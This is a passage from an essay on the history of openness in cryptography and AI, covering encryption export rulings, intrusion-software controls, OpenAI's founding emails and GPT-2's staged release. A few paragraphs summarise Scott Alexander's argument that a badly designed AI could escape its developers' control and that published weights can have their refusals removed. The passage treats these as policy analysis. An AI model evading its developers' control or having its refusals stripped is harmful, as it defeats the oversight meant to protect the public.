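2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁷² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

times as many trials. The person encrypting the message will hardly notice the difference.

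In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group that Gilmore had helped to found, showed how weak 56-bit keys had become by building a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000. It tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, so it would have needed about nine days to try them all. The table lists how long it would take to try every key of other lengths at that speed. On average, an attacker would find the key in half that time.

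| Key length | Where it was used | Time for the 1998 machine to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Mass-market software that could get a seven-day export review in 1996 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | Mass-market software that the US largely freed from controls in 2000 | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | Common in later software | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

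The last figure is nearly nine billion times the age of the universe. A machine a billion times faster would still take 120 billion years.

These numbers apply only to brute force. A mathematician may find a shortcut, as AI models began to do for some cryptography in 2026, and a thief can steal the key, as Heartbleed allowed. But if the cipher is sound, the offence-defence balance hugely favours the defender, even when the cipher is published. In Anderson's model of software flaws, publishing the source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Publishing a good cipher, by contrast, lets everyone lock their own messages while giving almost nobody a way to open other people's. Criminals can use it to hide from the police, which is a real drawback, but not to read their victims' mail.

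### Bernstein, Junger and source code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government's export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is practically impossible to reverse. He thought this was absurd, because a programmer can easily turn a hash function into an encryption program. He wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

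When Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, officials told him it was a munition. He would need a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English, and even the academic paper that described the method. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later the officials dropped the requirement for the paper.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher answered that source code must be compiled before it can do so, and that some functionality would not remove all protection anyway. She noted that computers would soon obey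 spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

Her objections to the licensing system were mostly about procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once an application had gone to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. A system with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review might have survived.

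Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and the court took no position on object code. There is an exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government had not claimed that Snuffle would do so.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use source code to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code just want to encrypt things. He therefore saw exporting it as more like supplying a tool than handing out leaflets. His description seems to fit model weights better than Fletcher's does. Researchers study weights, but most people who download a model presumably want to use it.

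The Ninth Circuit opinion often cited as establishing that code is speech stood for less than five months. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to the trial judge. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules. For instance, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm.

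Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reported that the judge had relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. He could return to court if officials threatened him over a specific activity. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, describes the outcome as a judgment for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. In both accounts, Bernstein could continue his work, but the court did not settle the constitutional question.

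Peter Junger's case is less famous but has more legal weight. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but might need a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge ruled against him, holding that the function of encryption code outweighs its expressive content.

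In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision. They compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that the code's function matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them. National security can outweigh free speech, but the judges did not decide whether it did here, because the rules had just changed, and they sent the case back.

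*Junger* therefore gives publishers of AI models some help, but not much. A court would first have to decide whether weights express ideas as source code does, and neither ruling settles that. If it decided they do, it would still have to consider what the model can do. That question has had some practical importance since June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Evidence that a model could help someone attack a hospital's network would presumably count for much more than evidence that a program could keep email private.

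### The 2000 rule on published source code

The cypherpunks' biggest legal gain came from a regulation. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. It also allowed programmers to post encryption source code online without any review, partly to accommodate open-source development. Programmers had to email the Bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time they posted it.

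The exception covered code whose owner did not charge a fee or royalty for products that others built with it. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained restricted. But anyone can download a public file, so the Bureau of Export Administration said that posting one did not count as knowingly exporting it to one of those countries.

Officials later applied similar reasoning to compiled programs. They stopped controlling published object code when the matching source code was also public because, according to their explanation quoted in Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software*, anyone could already download it. In 2021 they also dropped the email requirement for most published source code, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, but kept it for cryptography that uses unpublished or non-standard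 methods.

The rules ended up close to Hughes's view that nobody can control software once it is public. After years of trying to restrict encryption, officials had decided by 2000 that its availability and its value to commerce and privacy made most of the restrictions pointless. They had not concluded that publication is always harmless, and their reasons don't settle what a government should do about a more dangerous technology that nobody has published yet.

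### Lost wiretaps and "Keys Under Doormats"

The government's fears had some basis. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that encryption would make it harder to intercept foreign military messages and to follow terrorists and drug smugglers. Police worried about losing wiretaps, which can be the best evidence against organised crime.

For the first decade, encryption did little to hinder wiretaps. Blaze looked at the official report for 2010, which listed 3,194 legal wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them and still got the evidence in all six cases. He explained that a message has to be readable somewhere, usually on an ordinary computer or phone, and police can get it there.

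His figures are less reassuring now than they were in 2011. They covered only wiretaps and not, for example, locked phones that police had seized, and investigators may not have requested wiretaps they expected to fail. Phone makers and messaging companies later began encrypting much more by default. By 2019 the annual reports listed several hundred wiretaps whose contents police couldn't decipher.

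When American and British leaders began to ask for guaranteed access again, fifteen security experts, including Blaze, Anderson and Gilmore, responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that such access had become even harder to provide safely than in the 1990s. Many modern systems create a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so that someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would weaken that protection. It would also make systems more complicated, and so more prone to flaws like the one Blaze found in Clipper. Whoever held the access keys would become a major target for thieves and foreign spies. And if one government could demand access, a company would struggle to refuse others.

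This is a strong argument against a universal backdoor, and it gives a practical reason to distrust gatekeepers, since even an honest one can lose the keys. The experts argued that the proposed remedy would make ordinary users less safe. Their argument depends on encryption being mainly a form of defence, and it does not show that encryption never hinders the police.

### Export controls on intrusion software

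A less quoted precedent concerns software used for attack. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to add tools for "intrusion software" to their lists. They were responding to reports that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to repressive governments. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that gets past a device's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

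The negotiators controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and also the "technology" for developing it. They left out the software itself because otherwise the victim of an infected phone might become an exporter by carrying it across a border. The control on "technology" caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a vulnerability often has to show the software maker exactly how an attack would work, and the same explanation would help somebody build one.

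In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a strict version of the rule. Security companies and researchers sent in hundreds of comments, nearly all of them hostile, because they feared needing a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company or even to discuss one with a foreign colleague. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 American negotiators negotiated exemptions with the other members for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States brought its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

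The controls gave European authorities some power over spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had grown out of Gamma's business, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But Israel has not joined the agreement, and its regulators allowed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that then used it against journalists. Members can also approve harmful sales, because the agreement leaves each licensing decision to national officials.

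Export controls worked best when officials could identify a company, a customer and a sale. They were much harder to apply when someone gave a tool away, and the Wassenaar lists exempt software that is already in the public domain. Metasploit, for instance, is a free collection of working attacks that both security testers and criminals use. Its developers could publish it worldwide without a licence, while a company that sold a similar product privately to one foreign customer might need one.

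## OpenAI, 2015–2016: how these ideas entered AI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would develop advanced AI and share it widely. They borrowed the language of open source, and like the cypherpunks they disliked concentrated power. But they planned from the start not to share everything, as shown by their private emails, many of which became public after one founder sued the others. Of the three older ideas, they relied most on distrust of gatekeepers, which had been common in Silicon Valley for decades.

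### The hacker ethic and Tesla's patents

Steven Levy's book *Hackers* (1984) is the best-known expression of this distrust. Levy described MIT students around 1960 who wanted to use the university's IBM computer but had to hand their punched cards to official operators, whom they called the priesthood. The students much preferred a smaller machine they could operate themselves. Levy derived a "hacker ethic" from their habits. Its principles included that all information should be free and that people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. The book's last portrait is of Richard Stallman, who was then starting the GNU Project.

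Later that year Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, helped organise a conference for the people Levy had written about. Brand said there that "information wants to be free", because the cost of distributing it keeps falling. He also said, though people usually forget this part, that information wants to be expensive, because it can be so valuable to whoever receives it. A leading AI model is an extreme case of both, since it is very expensive to train and very cheap to copy.

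John Perry Barlow, who had founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with John Gilmore and Mitch Kapor, saw governments as the gatekeepers. In February 1996 President Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Barlow replied with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty there. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules the following year on First Amendment grounds, without accepting that the internet was outside the law.

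Elon Musk was more worried about large companies. In June 2014 he announced that Tesla, "in the spirit of the open source movement", would not sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. The comparison is loose, because patents are already public and Tesla gave up a legal right without revealing any secrets. The pledge also did not cover the source code in its cars. Musk expected Tesla to benefit too. He argued that a company leads by attracting the best engineers, and that an open-source approach would help Tesla do so. He and his colleagues used the same reasoning at OpenAI.

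### The plan for a rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and if AI was coming anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, probably the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

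Timothy May, like Altman, started from the belief that nobody could stop a technology. May concluded that governments would lose control of it, and he welcomed that. Altman concluded that it mattered a great deal who developed it first, which implies that somebody would control it for a while.

Altman set out the plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". They would keep discussing which work to open-source. Musk replied "Agree on all", according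 to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The people who wanted to distribute AI's power proposed to start by giving five people control over it. This may be consistent with their goal, since somebody has to decide when a technology is ready to share. But it is quite different from the hacker ethic and from Hughes's plan to write software that nobody could take back.

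The founders kept adding controls of this kind. In October Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In a November email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, he planned to have the bylaws require the board of directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk's first idea for a name, also in November, was "Freemind". He liked it because it suggested digital intelligence freely available to all, the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

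### The announcement

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs on 8 December. In Musk's version, the company's philosophy was to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, "in the spirit of liberty", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman kept the appeal to liberty and wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither draft mentions open source.

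Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, who had been a leading researcher at Google, signed OpenAI's founding announcement, OpenAI (2015). They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. They stated an intention but did not promise to publish everything. The closest thing to a formal commitment is in the certificate of incorporation, which said that the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and so left OpenAI to decide when that applied.

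One sentence of OpenAI's launch announcement exists in two versions. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quotes the same words. OpenAI's own page now omits "safely". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the shorter version six days after the launch, so the change may be almost as old as the announcement.

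### The Dr. Evil question

Musk and Altman were much less guarded in an interview with Levy marking the launch. Since *Hackers*, Levy had written *Crypto* (2001), a history of the cypherpunks and the fight over encryption. He asked whether OpenAI's technology might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" instead of only by Google. He said everything the group developed would be available to everyone, and people who modified it would not have to share their versions. Altman was therefore describing permissive open source, without the copyleft condition Stallman favoured.

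Levy then asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil, the film villain. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated "quite a bit". Altman answered that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good and can act together. He thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

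Altman said that other people's AIs would limit the harm an AI could do, which differs from the many-eyes claim that publishing an AI would make that AI safer. His argument depends on the balance between offence and defence. Suppose a thousand people have equally capable AIs and one of them wants to spread false rumours. The other 999 can probably check and correct most of what that person writes. If the same person wants to release a new virus, the others' greater numbers may not help much, because they need time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Anderson's comparison with the sheriff's men applies here too.

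In his answer, Altman also compares a world of many AIs only with the worst possible monopoly. He would have needed a separate argument to show that open release is safer than other possibilities, such as several competing companies under government supervision.

### What the founders borrowed

The founders borrowed from open source. Altman used the term privately in June 2015 and publicly in December, and it appears in the company's legal documents. Musk later claimed a stronger link. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that OpenAI "was created as an open source" nonprofit to counter Google, which was why he named it "Open" AI. He wrote that after falling out with the company, so his emails from 2015 are better evidence of what he thought at the time. In them, he wanted AI to be free to everyone but wrote little about source code.

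None of the founding emails, drafts or announcements cites the cypherpunks, PGP or the campaign for legal encryption. The founders argued in them that many people should have AI, but they did not use the many-eyes claim and said almost nothing about outsiders inspecting AI for faults.

OpenAI had some indirect connections to the cypherpunks. Levy knew their history well, but he was the interviewer. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's first donors, had founded the payments company PayPal, and he wrote in *Zero to One* (2014) that its early staff were obsessed with creating a digital currency "controlled by individuals instead of governments". Musk had also worked at PayPal. Patrick Lin, a philosopher quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), noted that some of OpenAI's backers had well-known libertarian views, which the public might not share. He asked who would decide what counted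 as a good outcome for all. A later email shows that the founders considered selling a cryptocurrency, but this was to raise money, not to promote openness, and Musk rejected the idea in January 2018.

This shows that the founders moved in circles where cypherpunk ideas were familiar, but not that those ideas shaped OpenAI, since people could easily come to distrust Google without having read Hughes or May.

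### DeepMind and the competition for researchers

The emails give much better evidence for two other motives, which are fear of DeepMind and the need to hire people.

Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news if it won. By his own account, he had argued about AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk's distrust of gatekeepers was therefore partly a distrust of particular people. A closed laboratory run by somebody he trusted might have worried him less, and in 2017 he asked for control of a for-profit version of OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this could let him become a dictator, which they had founded OpenAI to prevent.

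Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman also wanted a message that would appeal to researchers. OpenAI's starting offer was $175,000 a year, far below what some of them could earn elsewhere. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI and that its staff were "literally cornering people" at a conference. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000.

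A promise to publish helps recruit scientists, who want colleagues to read and build on their work. The Verge's launch-day report, *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit*, pointed out that Google, Facebook and Microsoft already let their researchers publish a lot. OpenAI's founders expected those companies to share less as their findings became more valuable. A nonprofit could offer researchers more freedom to publish, and would lose little by doing so until it had something worth keeping secret.

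### Alexander's objection

The best-known early criticism came from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex. He began with a parable in which some far-sighted people in 1920 worry that the first country to get the atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover how to build a bomb from Model T car parts, though a small mistake in building it would blow up half the planet. They then declare victory over atomic tyranny and mail the instructions to every household.

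Alexander's serious argument was about a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he tests each system until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't bother, so if the two are otherwise evenly matched, he finishes first. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download it and switch on the finished system while Dr. Good is still testing.

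Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose that each group able to build a dangerous AI has a 1% chance of being reckless enough to skip the tests, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that at least one of them is reckless is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 3% for three groups, but more than 99% if publication increases the number to 500. Altman could reply that one reckless group matters much less when 499 careful ones have AI that is just as good. The two sides disagree about whether the careful groups would have time to respond and could control their own systems.

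Alexander took both worries from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In what Bostrom's readers call a hard takeoff, AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. Alexander pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to people with spears, but only tens of thousands of years more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If AI progress is like that, there will be no period in which everyone has a useful AI and the many can restrain the few.

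The second worry was that nobody would know how to make a very powerful AI do what its owner intended. Alexander complained that both sides in the Levy interview talked about who would "use" superintelligence as if it were a microwave. He joked that if Dr. Evil could control one, we should celebrate, because somebody would have solved the hardest part of the problem. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

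He was also not very worried about an AI monopoly, the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent. People had once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to dominate everything, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He thought governments could break up or regulate an AI monopoly, and even a world run by Google seemed to him far better than human extinction. This is probably the weakest part of the essay. A government may not be able to control a company with much better AI than its own, and it may want the power for itself, as the cypherpunks feared.

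Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a fast takeoff was unlikely, because intelligence needs knowledge as well as computing power, and an AI has to interact with the world to acquire that knowledge. He argued that secret projects would therefore use a lot of resources and be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop them if the public demanded it. His defense of openness depends on governments having the power to police AI projects, which would not have appealed much to Barlow. A survey of the debate published by the Future of Life Institute recommended a compromise because complete openness and complete secrecy both looked very bad.

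So far AI has improved quickly, but over years and at several competing companies, which is closer to what OpenAI assumed in 2015 than to a one-month takeoff. That supports Altman's side of the argument about speed. It supports his side of the argument about control much less, because developers still have no reliable way to make sure a model does what they want.

### The email of 2 January 2016

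Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Musk about his recent interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". The writer said that openness was not a panacea for safety, that the approach was "actually very dangerous", and that Alexander had explained some of the more obvious reasons, then asked for Musk's counterarguments.

The first published copies of the email hid the sender's name. A trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that the sender was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He had an obvious interest in discouraging a rival, particularly one trying to hire the same people. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI's research director largely accepted it.

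Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard takeoff. He argued that if one occurred, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help any unscrupulous developer with overwhelming computing hardware to build unsafe AI. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

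Musk replied "Yup". It had taken less than an hour from Hassabis's email.

Sutskever's definition of openness was very different from the one Altman had given Levy three weeks earlier. Under Sutskever's, a company could keep its methods and models to itself and still call itself open, as long as it shared the benefits. By the GNU Project's test, that company would be offering an ordinary proprietary service. Sutskever's reasoning about risk was sensible, but the public didn't hear it at the time, and people who joined or supported OpenAI because of the interview had good reason to expect the openness Altman had described.

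On 21 March, Brockman sent Musk a more candid public answer, in the form of proposed replies to a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that OpenAI thought giving away its research was the best approach in the short term, but that "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He said OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. He repeated Altman's argument that many agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check, but said he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied "Sounds good".

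Neither email explains how OpenAI would recognise a dangerous technology or who outside the company could challenge its judgment. The founders had started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google to make such decisions alone.

### The 2026 trial

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in April 2026. His main complaint was that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business, but openness came up repeatedly. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the two men had stolen a charity devoted to "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that the "open" in the name "represents open source" (Robertson, 2026).

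OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted Musk with his "yup" and asked whether Musk's company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026). The answer damaged his claim that openness was a matter of principle for him, but it didn't settle what OpenAI had promised.

According to KTVU's *Live updates* on the closing arguments, OpenAI's defence said the company removed "open source" from its certificate of incorporation because it did not want to speed up its competitors. In 2016, Sutskever had justified secrecy by citing the danger of reckless developers. The two reasons can overlap, since a competitor may also be reckless, but a company with a commercial reason for secrecy has an obvious incentive to exaggerate the danger.

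The trial also showed that Altman could see a commercial use for openness. Willison (2026) quotes an email of 1 October 2022 in which Altman told the board he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. In general, he wrote, such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. A free model that weakens smaller rivals could leave the market with fewer gatekeepers or with more powerful ones, depending on whether those rivals would have survived anyway.

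On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a commitment to open source.

### Leakable algorithms and the cost of compute

The founders' argument and Alexander's objection both rested on the assumption that ideas would be the hard part of building AI. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because they lacked "key ideas", which came from top people. He thought large computer clusters were useful but played "a less important role". Alexander imagined that once researchers had worked out a few basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level and then superhuman intelligence mostly by changing a number in the program. If that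 was right, a published paper could be nearly as dangerous as a finished system.

OpenAI changed its mind within about eighteen months, after training AI to play the video game *Dota 2*. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before just to be competitive. The next month he asked to increase the company's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 and estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build human-level AI. That much money was harder to raise from donations.

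Computing costs also weakened the case for publishing as a way to restrain Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made this point to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. Even though open-source licences treat all users alike, an AI company with a hundred times the hardware can do far more with the same paper.

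Alexander revisited the dispute in a 2026 footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explained that he and other critics had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. In that case, anyone with an open model could have become a leading laboratory. He finds the actual situation less frightening because people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it. He is now neutral about open weights, although he expects governments to ban them after the first serious disaster.

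His footnote is a fair correction, but it is a little too hard on the critics, who underestimated the importance of hardware more than they overlooked it. Sutskever's reply to Hassabis had mentioned overwhelming hardware, and Alexander's Dr. Amoral needed a supercomputer. The footnote is also a little too generous to the critics' opponents, because people who can't afford to train an open-weight model's successor can still improve the model for particular purposes by fine-tuning it.

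The cost of computing makes some kinds of openness safer than Alexander feared and others riskier. In 2015 OpenAI mainly offered papers and code, so readers still had to find the hardware and pay for the training. When a developer publishes weights, it has already paid for the training, and someone who downloads them can use the model the same day, with its refusals intact or removed.

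## GPT-2, 2019: software disclosure rules applied to a language model

Three years after Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, the company announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld its weights. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from software security, where researchers had argued for years about when to publish a vulnerability. Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from that argument. A security researcher who delays publication gives the software maker time to fix a particular flaw, but it was never clear what anyone was supposed to fix while OpenAI waited.

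### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

Researchers who found a software vulnerability used to report it privately to the company that made the software. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that companies often ignored them, and some threatened legal action. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving details, but companies called such flaws "theoretical" until a hacker exploited one. Companies started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers began publishing everything, a practice called full disclosure. Schneier attributes this to economic incentives, because a flaw mostly harms users, so the company treats it as a publicity problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough.

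Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had called full disclosure "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming hackers. Published details do help attackers, but if Schneier's history is correct, Culp was asking researchers to give up the only thing that had made companies act.

The compromise was coordinated disclosure with a deadline. The policy of CERT/CC (2000), an American clearing house for vulnerability reports, was to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and the public 45 days later, usually whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC would describe flaws but would not distribute exploits (working attack code), because it thought they harmed far more people than they helped.

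Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later chose a deadline of 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019, since updated) explains that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had applied its deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 of them without a fix. The record is impressive, but Google has more influence than most people who report a flaw, and the team acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

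### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and it could continue almost any opening for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

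On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

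In May 2019, OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watching how people used each. Synced (2019) dates the last stage to 5 November.

| Released in 2019 | Weights | Share of full model | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train something similar |
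| August | 774 million | 50% | Several useful applications and no known malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the August version |

OpenAI also gave a few research institutions early access to the larger versions. This part of the plan most resembles coordinated disclosure, since the partners were supposed to help society prepare, but OpenAI chose them itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

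### What the partners found

OpenAI reported in August that Cornell researchers had shown people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, an early argument from marginal risk.

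A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that any had.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full GPT-2 model, but OpenAI estimated that a website would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a site received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would catch 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag 990 written by people.

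When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The finding is reassuring but rather weak, because spammers don't usually say which software they use, and for most of the nine months before the full release the public had only versions at most half the size of the full model. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's caution prevented misuse or there was little to prevent.

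### The critics

Some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's handling of the release as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the idea of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would eventually need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was making one because none existed.

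A more practical objection was that other people could build the model anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It wrote that month that nobody had published a full-size model, but before the month ended, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. Withholding the weights had therefore delayed the publication of a full-size model by about six months. The value of that delay depends on how people used it, and the main results were some studies of fake text and some imperfect detectors.

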